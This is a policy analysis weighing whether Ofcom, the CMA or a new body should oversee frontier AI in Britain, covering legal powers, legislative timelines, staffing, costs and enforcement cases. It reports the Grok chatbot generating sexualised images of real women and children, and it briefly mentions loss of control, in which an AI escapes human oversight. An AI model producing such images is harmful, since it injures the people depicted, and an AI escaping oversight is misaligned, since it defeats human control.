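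In July 2026 Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the Financial Conduct Authority, recommended that the regulator decide within three to six months whether to review the general-purpose models outside its remit. More than a quarter of British consumers already trust such tools for financial advice, according to The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*. Mills also suggested powers to audit algorithms for fairness and to fine those responsible for harm to consumers. These proposals are meant to protect people who take financial advice from chatbots, and would add little to the supervision of dangerous capabilities.

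### The six tasks under existing law

At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether any of the three regulators present could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission said it could not. Malcolm said the ICO had no veto, only the consultation procedure for high-risk processing.

Breeze did not speak for Ofcom, but the Online Safety Act gives Ofcom no approval power either. A provider must carry out a new risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, but it does not need Ofcom's permission to go ahead. Ofcom has experience of giving permission in advance because it licenses broadcasters and users of radio spectrum, but it has no such system for AI models.

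In the table below, "partly" means the regulator can do the task only for the services, companies or data that its own law covers. The table omits the AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill because the bill is not yet law.

| Task | Ofcom | CMA | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain access to models | Partly: demonstrations and tests by regulated services (Online Safety Act, s 100) | Partly: demonstrations and tests by designated firms (2024 Act, s 69) | Partly: information and assessments about personal data (Data Protection Act 2018, ss 142 and 146) |
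| Test models before release | No: providers assess their own risks (Online Safety Act, s 9) | No | No: consultation covers data risks only (UK GDPR, Art 36) |
| Check safety evidence | Partly: risk assessments and expert reports (Online Safety Act, ss 9 and 104) | Partly: misleading claims to consumers (2024 Act, Parts 3 and 4) | Partly: impact assessments and technical reports (UK GDPR, Art 35; 2025 Act) |
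| Supervise internal models | No | No | Partly: if the company processes personal data (UK GDPR) |
| Receive incident reports | Partly: from network operators, not developers (Communications Act, s 105K; 2018 Regulations, reg 11) | No | Partly: personal data breaches, normally within 72 hours (UK GDPR, Art 33) |
| Order a pause or withdrawal | Partly: court orders against services that break their duties (Online Safety Act, ss 144–147) | No: it can stop a misleading sales practice (2024 Act, Part 3) | Partly: orders to stop unlawful processing (Data Protection Act 2018, s 149) |

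Together, these partial powers would not form a system for overseeing frontier models. Suppose a developer had finished a model that could break into well-defended networks and planned to release it in a month. The ICO could ask about personal data in the training set. The CMA could ask how the release would affect competition, if it had designated the developer. Ofcom could warn phone companies to prepare. None of them could insist on testing the model's hacking ability or delay the release because of it.

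AISI might test the model, but it would need the developer's consent. The AI minister, Narayan, told MPs in October that the government had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to retain AISI's access to the most powerful models before their release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It succeeded, and AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An overseer with a legal right of access would not have had to rely on persuasion. In a Cabinet Office press release the same day, Narayan told the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". No British regulator had the power to order this on grounds of catastrophic risk.

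### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill gives existing regulators stronger powers to protect essential services from cyberattacks. It builds on the 2018 regulations, under which different regulators supervise different sectors, and also covers companies that supply those services. In the version the government introduced, a regulator could designate a business as a critical supplier if it directly supplied the provider of an essential service and an incident affecting the business could seriously disrupt that service.

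Narayan said on 12 October that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

On Smith's broad reading, the clause would give ministers themselves the power to inspect and test. They could use it on AI companies anywhere in the world and impose sanctions on those that refused. The clause could even apply to a developer because an essential service used a product built on the developer's open-weight model, whether or not the developer knew the service existed.

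Telecompaper describes a more modest aim of helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. It says secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. The two accounts are compatible, because ministers can take a wide power for a limited purpose. The regulations will matter more than the clause because they would determine which developers have duties and what counts as an incident.

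The clause was still before Parliament in late November. Smith complained that the government had introduced it at the last stage that allowed substantive changes, leaving only one day for real scrutiny.

If enacted as Smith describes, the clause could let the government access some models, order tests and collect incident reports. It would still not cover models that a developer used only internally. If ministers gave enforcement to the sector regulators, a developer that supplied hospitals, phone companies and power stations might have to answer to several regulators about the same model.

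Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed another approach in September. UK Parliament amendment papers refer to a new clause that would give AISI powers to set and enforce standards and carry out inspections. That would have made AISI a regulator, with resulting difficulties over independence and cooperation.

### What still needs an Act of Parliament

Three of the six tasks clearly require a new Act, whichever body does them: compulsory testing before release, supervision of models that a company uses only internally, and orders to stop or withdraw a model because of what it can do. The ICO has some powers over the second and third, but only to protect personal data. A general right of access to unreleased models would also need an Act, since section 100 of the Online Safety Act and section 69 of the 2024 Act both depend on the company already being within the regulator's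 remit.

Ministers could make some progress on the other tasks without introducing another bill. Regulations under section 216A of the Online Safety Act might oblige chatbot providers to produce evidence about certain criminal uses. If the cyber bill passes with its AI clause, regulations under that clause might create a duty to report some incidents. Both routes would leave gaps, but they would be quicker than a new bill. The first would favour Ofcom because it already enforces the Online Safety Act.

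The cyber bill consists mostly of new powers and duties for existing regulators, so its timetable gives some idea of how long the extension option takes. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) lists the dates of the bill's early stages.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Introduction in the Commons | 12 November 2025 |
| Commons second reading | 6 January 2026 |
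| End of Commons committee stage | 24 February 2026 |
| Commons report stage and third reading | 16 June 2026 |
| Lords second reading | 14 July 2026 |
| Lords committee stage | 1 and 3 September 2026 |

Although the bill did not have to create a regulator, it had still not passed more than a year after its introduction. The law firm Pinsent Masons said in July that implementation was planned to run into 2029, and worried that the reorganisation of government departments would delay it further.

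A frontier AI bill could be shorter, because it would cover a few developers instead of thousands of operators and suppliers. It could also be more contentious. MPs and peers would have to settle how to define a frontier model, when a release can be stopped, how to treat open-weight models and what rights companies have to appeal. They would have the same arguments whether the bill named Ofcom or a new body.

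If the government chose an existing regulator, it could leave out clauses on a new board, its appointments, its accounts and the transfer of staff. It could also apply existing rules on information, fines and appeals to the new duties instead of drafting new ones. But much of that material is routine, and Parliament could copy it for a new regulator as well. Extending an existing regulator's remit would probably save weeks of parliamentary time, but seems unlikely to save a year.

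Using an existing regulator could save more time after royal assent, because Ofcom or the CMA could begin consulting on codes while a new body was still hiring people to write them. Ministers could reduce the new body's delay by setting it up in shadow form, without its legal powers, while the bill was still in Parliament.

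## Ofcom's record as online safety regulator

In April 2019, ministers proposed a regulator for social media and search companies to address harmful content online, but left open whether it would be a new or existing body. They chose Ofcom the following year. This is the closest British precedent for assigning frontier AI oversight to an existing regulator, and Ofcom has now held its online safety powers long enough to have a record.

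### Why ministers chose Ofcom

The 2019 white paper mentioned only one existing regulator, Ofcom, as a candidate. The public consultation drew 2,439 responses and produced no clear preference. Some respondents feared that the work would overwhelm an existing regulator, but recognised that building a new one would be hard, and suggested a temporary body. Some children's charities wanted an interim body because the harms were urgent. Most big technology companies did not mind who regulated them as long as the regulator had the skills and resources. In its response, titled *Online Harms White Paper*, BILETA, an association of technology law academics, was sceptical about creating a new regulator.

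In February 2020 the UK government said the role suited an existing regulator "with a proven track record of experience, expertise and credibility", and that it was minded to appoint Ofcom. Its press release, *Government minded to appoint Ofcom as online harms regulator*, cited Ofcom's independence and its experience with broadcasting and telecoms. Ministers gave their fullest explanation in December 2020, when they confirmed the choice in the UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2020) response. They had compared the options for effectiveness, efficiency and strategic coherence, though the response contains no scores or costs for a new body.

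Ministers gave four main reasons for choosing Ofcom as the online safety regulator. Ofcom had just begun to regulate video-sharing platforms, under rules with similar aims. Its broadcasting work had given it practice in weighing protection from harm against freedom of expression. It already knew many technology companies and had dealt with large numbers of small businesses. It could also start preparing before Parliament passed the law.

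Only the last of these applies fully to frontier AI. Ofcom has no smaller AI regime to practise on, its broadcasting work has little relevance to dangerous capabilities, and it already deals with only some of the developers. Even in 2020, ministers accepted that Ofcom needed more technical expertise, including in AI.

### From white paper to first fine

*Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, traces the early history. The following timeline adds the dates on which the main duties took effect.

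| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | Government publishes the white paper |
| February 2020 | Ministers say they are minded to appoint Ofcom |
| December 2020 | Ministers confirm Ofcom; the Treasury provides money for preparation |
| May 2021 | Government publishes a draft bill |
| March 2022 | The bill enters the Commons |
| January 2023 | The bill enters the Lords |
| October 2023 | Royal assent |
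| November 2023 | Ofcom begins consulting on its codes for illegal content |
| December 2024 | Ofcom publishes the final codes |
| January 2025 | Duty on publishers of pornography to check ages takes effect |
| March 2025 | Duties on illegal content take effect |
| July 2025 | Duties to protect children take effect |
| October 2025 | Ofcom issues its first fine under the Act |

The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025, 71 months after the white paper. The government spent the first 35 months developing the policy and drafting the bill, including ten months after it published a draft, which a parliamentary committee examined. Parliament then took 19 months to pass the bill, and the duties took effect 17 months later.

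Ofcom spent most of those 17 months consulting. It published its first proposals two weeks after royal assent and the final codes 13 months later. Companies then had three months to assess the risks on their services.

Recruitment added little or nothing to the total, because Ofcom did it while the bill was still in progress. It had 346 online safety staff by March 2023, seven months before royal assent. It had planned to issue its first consultation within 100 days of receiving its powers, but it used the bill's delays to prepare and issued the consultation before most of those powers had come into force.

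Preparing early risked wasted work because ministers kept changing the bill. They added duties on fraudulent advertising and pornography, dropped the duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults, and announced further amendments as late as June 2023. Ofcom reduced this risk by concentrating its early research on illegal content and child safety, which stayed in the bill throughout. It also warned the National Audit Office that recruits might lose interest or leave if the bill took much longer.

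In 2023 Ofcom expected to have the whole online safety regime in operation in 2025, but the additional duties on the largest services are not due until 2027, according to the UK government's *Communications Act 2003* report on ministers' functions. The delay has several causes, including a High Court challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to the rules for deciding which services count as the largest. The foundation lost in August 2025.

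### What a new regulator would have changed

A new regulator would not have shortened the 54 months before royal assent. Ministers would still have had to settle the policy, and Parliament would still have argued about free speech. It also would not have shortened the consultation, which the Act requires, or the three months companies had for their risk assessments.

A new regulator would probably have lost time on recruitment. Ofcom took 27 months from receiving Treasury money to reach 346 online safety staff, and it started with a payroll, a personnel department and almost 960 employees. A new body recruiting at the same pace from royal assent would have reached that number in January 2026. If ministers had set it up in shadow form when MPs first debated the bill in April 2022, it would have done so in July 2024, in the middle of the consultation on codes. It could have begun drafting the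 codes with far fewer people, so the likely delay is between a few months and two years.

Funding would have been another obstacle to setting up a new body. Ofcom paid for its preparations from the fees it collects for radio spectrum licences, which it would otherwise have handed to the Treasury. A new body would have had no such income, so ministers would have had to fund it from a departmental budget.

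The saving would be smaller for frontier AI. An overseer of a dozen developers might need 50 or 100 people at first instead of 346, and a new body could recruit that many faster. Ofcom would also have little advantage over a new body in recruiting scientists who can test models.

### Staff and costs

In July 2020 Ofcom estimated that online safety would require almost 350 extra staff, increasing its workforce by more than 35%. By February 2023 the estimate had risen to more than 450, partly because ministers had widened the bill and partly because Ofcom had decided to create a team to supervise companies directly. Ofcom had learned from its first year regulating video-sharing platforms that it needed to spend more time dealing with them.

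| Financial year | Online safety cost (£ million) |
|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 2.7 |
| 2021–22 | 14.7 |
| 2022–23 | 38.2 |
| 2023–24 (budget cap) | 47.0 |
| 2024–25 (provisional estimate) | 66.0 |
| Total | 168.6 |

These are the National Audit Office's figures from spring 2023, so the last two years are forecasts. In 2021 Ofcom expected to finish its preparations by March 2024 for £110.5 million. The later total is higher because it includes an extra year of work before companies began paying fees, and because the bill's scope widened. The £66 million for 2024–25 is the closest to an annual running cost, though it still includes some preparation.

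Much of this cost comes from the size of the regime. Ofcom's preliminary estimate was that the Act would cover more than 100,000 services, most of them based overseas and new to Ofcom. It had to write more than 40 codes, guidance documents and other publications, and build five IT platforms, including one for companies to register. A frontier AI overseer would have few enough developers to list in a spreadsheet, but it would need computing power and secure laboratories, which Ofcom's online safety work does not require.

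The National Audit Office concluded that Ofcom had made a good start and had taken the steps it reasonably could by mid-2023. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, took evidence from Ofcom that December (Public Accounts Committee, 2023) and published *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2024) the following February. They were concerned that Ofcom would rely on automated systems to check compliance and had not finished building them. According to PoliticsHome (2024), Ofcom replied that it was on track and that the committee had recognised its "swift start". Both inquiries took place before any safety duty applied, so they are good evidence of Ofcom's ability to prepare but no evidence of its ability to enforce.

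### Investigations, fines and effects on users

Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, the regulator's first with full online safety powers. Ofcom investigated nearly 100 services and issued 18 fines. The first was £20,000 for 4chan, an American message board that had ignored legal demands for information. Six of the services it fined had failed to carry out effective age checks.

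Much of this work has concerned pornography. Ofcom opened its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) in January 2025, and later that year it fined AVS Group, a pornography provider, £1 million. On 4 September 2026 it fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer an information request. The site has since introduced checks. Later that month Ofcom opened an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub.

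These cases show that Ofcom can run many investigations at once and punish companies that withhold information, which an AI overseer would also have to do. But an AI developer would have better lawyers than most pornography sites, and judging whether it has done enough to stop its model from helping a hacker is much harder than checking whether a site has an age check.

Ofcom has fined large companies in its older work regulating telecoms and post. In the same year it fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for failing to protect customers with telecare alarms, which summon help for elderly or disabled people, and Royal Mail £21 million for late deliveries. Ofcom had already fined Royal Mail £5.6 million in 2023 and £10.5 million in 2024, yet in 2024–25 the company still delivered only 77% of first-class letters on time, against a target of 93%. A wealthy AI developer might likewise treat fines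 as a cost of doing business unless they were much larger or the regulator could stop a release.

There is less evidence about the effects on users. Ofcom reports that millions of daily visits to pornography sites now require age checks, and that X, Telegram, Discord and Reddit have introduced age controls. These are real changes in what companies do, but they do not show how many children get round the checks or whether children now see less harmful content overall.

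The National Audit Office had anticipated this problem, warning of important gaps in the data needed to evaluate the regime and expecting that users might notice little at first. Surveys in 2022, which provide a rough baseline, found that 68% of internet users aged 13 to 17 had experienced at least one potential online harm in the previous four weeks. Even if that percentage fell, it would be hard to separate Ofcom's influence from changes in technology or in teenagers' habits.

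In October 2026 X gave Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. X was reviewing user reports faster, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively the company removed illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

### The Grok investigation

Ofcom's most important AI case concerns Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025, reports emerged that people were asking Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children. Grok produced realistic images, which then spread across X, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

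Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The law firm RPC noted in *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* that X had meanwhile restricted the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, and that it later said it had taken further measures.

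Ofcom could investigate X because users share content with each other on it. It could ask whether X had assessed the risk of such images, tried to prevent them from spreading, and removed them quickly. It could also demand information, and began to do so within a week. If it found a breach, it could fine X and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block the site.

Ofcom could do much less about xAI. Grok also exists as a separate app, and on 3 February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because of how the Act treats chatbots. It could consider only whether xAI had to check users' ages before showing them pornographic content. Ofcom could therefore act on an image posted on X, but not on Grok generating the same image in a private conversation. The ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI the same day, which included how they had developed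 Grok.

A block on X was unlikely in the short term. Ofcom said the law sets a high bar for applications to block a service and that it would not make them routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok by the time Ofcom opened its investigation, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

Ofcom narrowed the case in October, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been behind an age gate. This fault was not directly connected with the original reports about Grok. X fixed it at once, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

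The investigation was still open at the start of December, almost 11 months after it began. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision, which must come before any fine and which X would have the right to answer. It had promised another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom opened a formal case within a week of first contacting X, and X changed its product within days. This supports the case for having Ofcom oversee frontier AI, but X was also facing public outrage and action by other governments, so the change was not due to Ofcom alone. Ofcom has been slow to reach a legal decision. A developer that wanted to release a dangerous model would have done so long before an investigation of this length finished.

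A new regulator would not necessarily be faster than Ofcom. Parliament required Ofcom to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply, and courts would expect similar fairness from any regulator that could impose large fines. If Parliament wants an AI regulator to stop a release within days, it will have to give that regulator, whether new or existing, the power to issue a temporary order that takes effect before the full investigation, with a quick appeal.

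### Slowness, caution and chatbots

Critics of Ofcom's online safety work make three main complaints.

Critics say first that Ofcom is too slow. In late 2025 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, warned that Ofcom risked losing public trust if it did not use its powers. In the 2026 annual report, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, defends the pace of its investigations, arguing that following legal process takes time but makes decisions fair and robust. This is a reasonable answer for a fine that a company will challenge in court, but it is less convincing as a defence of the whole timetable, because Ofcom chose how much to put into its first codes and how long to spend on them.

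Critics also complain that Ofcom is too cautious. When it published its first codes, the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, objected that they contained no measure aimed specifically at suicide and self-harm material. Ofcom replied that the codes were a starting point and that it would add to them. It has since done so, and in September 2026 it told companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Starting with basic rules and strengthening them later would be riskier for frontier AI, because one release under weak rules could do lasting harm.

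Ofcom also prefers persuasion to punishment in some cases. It argues that private pressure from supervisors can change a company's behaviour faster than a formal investigation, according to *Ofcom outlines broader enforcement priorities under UK Online Safety Act*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The Grok case gives this some support. But outsiders cannot see what Ofcom asked for or accepted, so they have to trust its account.

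The third complaint is that Ofcom has been unclear about chatbots. Parliament is partly to blame. The Online Safety Bill entered the Commons eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its categories suit social networks and search engines better than a chatbot that talks to one person. In its February statement on Grok, Ofcom repeated the rules it had explained in 2025 and said that any change to its powers was a matter for the government and Parliament.

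MPs have also blamed ministers. In a letter reported in Digital Watch's *UK committee urges stronger online safety protections*, the Commons science committee called for stronger enforcement of existing age restrictions and said that government inaction was not an option. The committee complained that the government had accepted almost all the conclusions of its 2025 report on misinformation but rejected almost all the recommendations. If the law is too narrow, a new regulator enforcing the same law would face the same criticism.

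### The free-speech dispute with the United States

Other critics think Ofcom does too much. Musk said that people attacking Grok wanted an "excuse for censorship". Two American forums, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. They argued that its demands violated the First Amendment right to free speech and that it had no authority over American companies with no presence in Britain. The same month, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission cited the Online Safety Act in warning large technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy foreign governments. Republicans in Congress have made similar objections.

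Ofcom holds that a company serving people in Britain has to protect them under British law, wherever the company is based. When it opened the Grok case, Ofcom described its job as judging whether companies had protected people in the UK from content that is illegal in the UK. The Act does not require a company to remove anything for users in the United States. But some companies may find it cheaper to apply one rule everywhere, which is part of what worries American critics.

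Ofcom could face this dispute again in an AI role because most frontier developers are American. The censorship charge should be harder to sustain against a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, which has little to do with anybody's opinions. A developer might still argue that publishing a model's weights is speech, since American courts have sometimes protected computer code as speech. If Ofcom were also investigating X over illegal posts, American politicians could easily present a safety test as more censorship.

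A new body would have the modest advantage of not carrying that history. The advantage is modest because some of the American objection is to any foreign government regulating American companies. It would be easier to enforce rules against frontier developers than against 4chan. Several have London offices and many British customers, so they have more to lose by ignoring a British regulator.

### Ofcom's growing list of duties

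Ofcom replaced five regulators of broadcasting, telecoms and radio spectrum and received its full powers in 2003. Parliament and ministers have added to its work ever since.

| Year | Main addition |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Postal services |
| 2016 | Direct regulation of on-demand programmes |
| 2017 | The BBC |
| 2020 | Video-sharing platforms based in the UK |
| 2023 | Online safety |
| 2025 | Phone-paid services, after absorbing their separate regulator |
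| 2026 | Possible duties on AI chatbots and on children's access, if ministers make regulations |

In its plan of work for 2025–26, listed among its *Annual reports and plans*, Ofcom called the Online Safety Act the biggest expansion of its powers in twenty years. Ministers plan to restrict under-16s' use of social media, and Ofcom would be the natural body to check that companies complied. This would draw on the same age-check specialists who are now pursuing pornography sites. Ofcom also expects to take on responsibility for data centres under the cyber security bill.

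Whether Ofcom's online safety role counts as mandate creep depends on how broadly one reads its purpose. In 2020 ministers called online safety a "logical extension" of its remit. That description is fair, because people now get much of their news and entertainment from online platforms. Frontier AI would stretch Ofcom's purpose further, because many of its dangers are unrelated to what people read or watch.

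Evidence that the growth has harmed Ofcom's older work is weak. In the year to March 2026 it completed a five-year plan for broadband regulation, dealt with 65,968 broadcasting complaints and imposed the large fines on Royal Mail and Virgin Media. In June the National Audit Office found that Ofcom needed to improve how it regulated broadband for vulnerable consumers, as ISPreview reported in *NAO Finds Ofcom Must Improve UK Broadband Regs for Vulnerable Consumers* (2026). That could be a sign of overload, but it could also have many other causes, and nothing published so far connects it with online safety.

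Ofcom's older duties have probably held up partly because online safety was funded separately. Spectrum income met the early costs, and fees from online companies are meant to cover the costs now, so the new work did not compete with telecoms or post for money. AI oversight could be funded the same way, though this would not ease the demands on the board's time.

Ofcom estimates that absorbing the phone-paid services regulator will save £6.7 million over five years, or about £1.3 million a year. This economy of scope is small next to the tens of millions of pounds that online safety costs each year. It also comes from cutting the overheads of an existing body, whereas giving Ofcom oversight of frontier AI would only avoid creating new ones.

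### From 100,000 services to a handful of developers

The part of Ofcom's online safety work that would transfer best to frontier AI is probably the team that supervises the companies Ofcom expected to be the 20 largest and riskiest. The team builds a continuing relationship with each company and tries to secure changes before harm occurs. A frontier AI overseer would work in much the same way with perhaps a dozen developers. Ofcom's experience of fining companies that withhold information would also transfer.

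Ofcom's systems for dealing with thousands of small providers, and much of its approach to rule-making, would be nearly useless for overseeing frontier AI. A code for 100,000 services has to be general, and long consultation is worthwhile because nobody can talk to every provider. An AI overseer could discuss a draft rule with every frontier developer in a fortnight. It would need to, because a rule that took 13 months to finalise might describe models that companies had already replaced. Ofcom would have to abandon habits that made sense for online safety, while a new body could start without them.

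Each company matters more when a regulator oversees only a few. Ofcom can correct a misjudgment about a small forum later without most internet users noticing, but a misjudgment about one of a dozen AI developers may affect a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Online safety law also requires only proportionate steps from companies, which allows for some illegal posts getting through. Ofcom is used to making common harms less frequent, and would have to learn to prevent a harm that must not happen even once.

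## The records of the CMA and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Ofcom built its online safety regime for more than 100,000 services. The CMA's digital markets regime is much closer in scale to frontier AI oversight. It applies to two companies, Google and Apple, and may soon apply to Microsoft.

### A unit without powers

In March 2019 a government-appointed panel led by the American economist Jason Furman recommended new competition rules for the largest digital firms and a unit to enforce them. The panel did not decide whether the unit should stand alone or sit inside the CMA or Ofcom, much the same choice Parliament would face over frontier AI. The legislation for the new rules was still going through Parliament almost five years later, according to Clifford Chance's *The UK Competition and Markets Authority sets out its provisional approach* (2024).

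In April 2021, before the law was passed, ministers set up the Digital Markets Unit inside the CMA in shadow form. The UK government's *Digital Markets Unit (non-statutory)* (2021) set out its terms of reference, which were to hire staff, draft guidance, advise ministers on the design of the regime and gather evidence using the CMA's existing powers. The unit agreed its programme of advice with officials from the Treasury and two other departments. That made sense for a team helping to design a law, but it also meant that a future regulator spent its first years working closely with ministers' officials.

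The unit had money for 55 to 60 people in its first year. About half were in post by May 2021, and the CMA expected to fill the other posts by the summer, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* (2021). The unit still had about 60 staff in January 2024, and the CMA planned to have around 200 people across the organisation working on the regime once its powers began, according to Covington's *The UK's New Digital Markets Regime* (2024).

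The 2021 terms of reference mentioned creating a "statutory body", but the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the powers to the CMA itself, and the unit remained a team within it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Furman panel recommends the regime |
| April 2021 | Digital Markets Unit starts in shadow form |
| April 2023 | Government introduces the bill |
| May 2024 | Royal assent |
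| January 2025 | Powers take effect; CMA opens its first three investigations |
| October 2025 | CMA designates Google for search, and Google and Apple for their mobile platforms |
| April 2026 | Voluntary commitments by Apple and Google take effect |
| May 2026 | CMA opens an investigation into Microsoft's business software |
| June 2026 | CMA imposes its first three conduct requirements, all on Google |
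| October 2026 | CMA proposes to designate Microsoft |
| February 2027 | Deadline for the final decision on Microsoft |

### Whether the shadow period saved time

The CMA took just over 24 months from royal assent to impose its first conduct requirement, the regime's name for a binding rule on a designated firm. It waited seven months for its powers, spent nine deciding whether to designate Google, and nearly eight more consulting on the rule and finalising it. It gave Google nine months, until March 2027, to comply in full. Ofcom had almost as long as the CMA to prepare before its own Act passed, and its illegal content duties, which cover far more companies, came into force 17 months after royal assent.

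The comparison is a little unfair to the CMA, because Parliament made it prove that each firm had entrenched market power before it could write any rules. A frontier AI law could avoid that stage by defining the regulated developers in the Act or by setting an objective threshold.

The shadow period saved some time, since the CMA could open investigations in the same month its powers took effect. It probably saved little time on recruitment. The unit filled half its posts within weeks in 2021, so if the CMA had started hiring at royal assent, it could have filled most of them during the seven months before the powers began.

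The evidence the unit gathered was probably more useful. While the bill was pending, the CMA used its older powers to study Apple's and Google's mobile platforms for a year, so it already understood these businesses when it investigated them in 2025. A new regulator in shadow form could not have compelled anyone to give it documents. An existing regulator would have less of this advantage with frontier AI, because neither the CMA nor Ofcom has a general power to study dangerous capabilities, and AISI already knows more about them than either does.

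Most of the delay was political. The unit existed for 37 months before royal assent, and more preparation would not have made ministers find parliamentary time sooner.

### Results with Google, Apple and Microsoft

Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK. On 3 June 2026 the CMA required it to let publishers, such as newspapers, keep their content out of the AI features in its search results and out of the fine-tuning of AI models. Google must also credit publishers with clear links, and report on its compliance every six months for the first year. Two weeks later the CMA required Google to rank results by objective criteria, including in AI-generated results (*Google search fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026). A separate requirement, imposed at the same time, was to help users move their search data to other companies.

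Google announced a major redesign of its search service in May, while the CMA was finalising the publisher rule. The CMA said the rule would apply to the new design too. A rule that describes a result, such as publishers being able to opt out, can still apply when the product changes. Rules on frontier models would also need to remain applicable as the models change.

The CMA took a softer approach with mobile platforms, accepting commitments from Apple and Google to treat app developers more fairly and be more open about access to device features. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, called these voluntary commitments unexpected and complained of "considerable delay" before the CMA used its powers at all. *The tiger awakes*, by the law firm Steptoe, stresses that businesses harmed by a breach can enforce conduct requirements but not voluntary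 commitments. The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) defends the commitments as a swift and uncontested improvement, backed by monitoring.

The CMA's work on cloud computing shows the strengths and limits of persuasion. In March 2026 the CMA announced that Microsoft and Amazon would make it easier to combine their cloud services with others and would address the fees they charge customers for moving data out. It had not designated either firm. But by October it had concluded that further action could improve customers' choice (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026), and in November it was still collecting evidence from cloud developers.

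The CMA's preference for the quickest workable agreement suits markets, where an app developer can usually survive waiting a few months for Apple to keep a promise. This approach carries the same danger for frontier AI as Ofcom's practice of starting with basic rules and strengthening them later.

The CMA's next test is its investigation into whether Microsoft uses its hold on business software to disadvantage rivals, including companies that want their AI tools to work with Microsoft's programs. Consultation on the proposed designation has closed, and the CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

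The CMA also has long experience of defending its decisions in court. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the CMA's 2021 finding that the drug company Advanz had overcharged the NHS for a thyroid medicine. Fines in the case totalled £99 million. The CMA's legal service cost £21.7 million in 2025–26, more than three times what it spent on the Digital Markets Unit. A new AI regulator would have to build a similar legal team or borrow one.

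### Fewer people after the powers arrived

The CMA shrank just as its digital markets powers took effect. Its workforce fell from 1,145 full-time equivalents to 988 in the year to November 2025, after it offered staff a voluntary exit scheme (Menon, 2026, *Workforce at UK CMA shrinks 14% amid exit program*). Freedom of information figures show that the Digital Markets Unit lost 16% of its staff after the start of 2025, while critics were calling its enforcement under-powered (Menon, 2026, *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk since getting powers*).

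The CMA handed back £12.3 million of the £148.4 million that Parliament had voted for its day-to-day budget that year, so Parliament had not forced these cuts by refusing it money. The CMA attributes the underspend to efficiency and some postponed work. An AI team inside the CMA could lose staff in the same way unless Parliament protected the team's budget.

The accounts also show roughly what it costs to supervise a few very large firms. The Digital Markets Unit spent £6.4 million in 2025–26, but the CMA is charging Google and Apple £6.8 million for the regime's costs from October to March alone, presumably because lawyers, economists and data specialists in other teams also work on it. At that rate a full year would cost nearly £14 million, which is about a fifth of Ofcom's estimate for a year of online safety regulation and includes no money for testing AI models.

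The levy goes to the Treasury, so it does not automatically increase the CMA's budget. If Parliament wanted AI developers to pay for their own supervision, it would have to say whether the regulator could keep the money.

### Reviews of AI models and partnerships

The CMA began a review of foundation models in May 2023 and published its first report that September. It examined how the market might develop and left safety, copyright and privacy to others. Hayley Fletcher, who led the work, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the CMA had considered outcomes ranging from strong competition to a market controlled by a few firms, and then looked for what would make either more likely (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

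The CMA used this to draw up principles for the industry, including fair dealing and wide access to the data, computing power and expertise that developers need. The principles were not legally binding, although competition and consumer law already covered some of the conduct they described. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Will Hayter of the Digital Markets Unit told MPs that the CMA was "certainly not aiming to regulate AI". The CMA wanted to understand the market while it was still forming.

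In an April 2024 update, the CMA identified more than 90 partnerships and investments linking AI companies to Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It worried that these firms could use such deals to protect their position. It also examined several deals under merger law, which applies only if one business gains enough influence over another and the businesses are large enough in the UK.

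| Partnership | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
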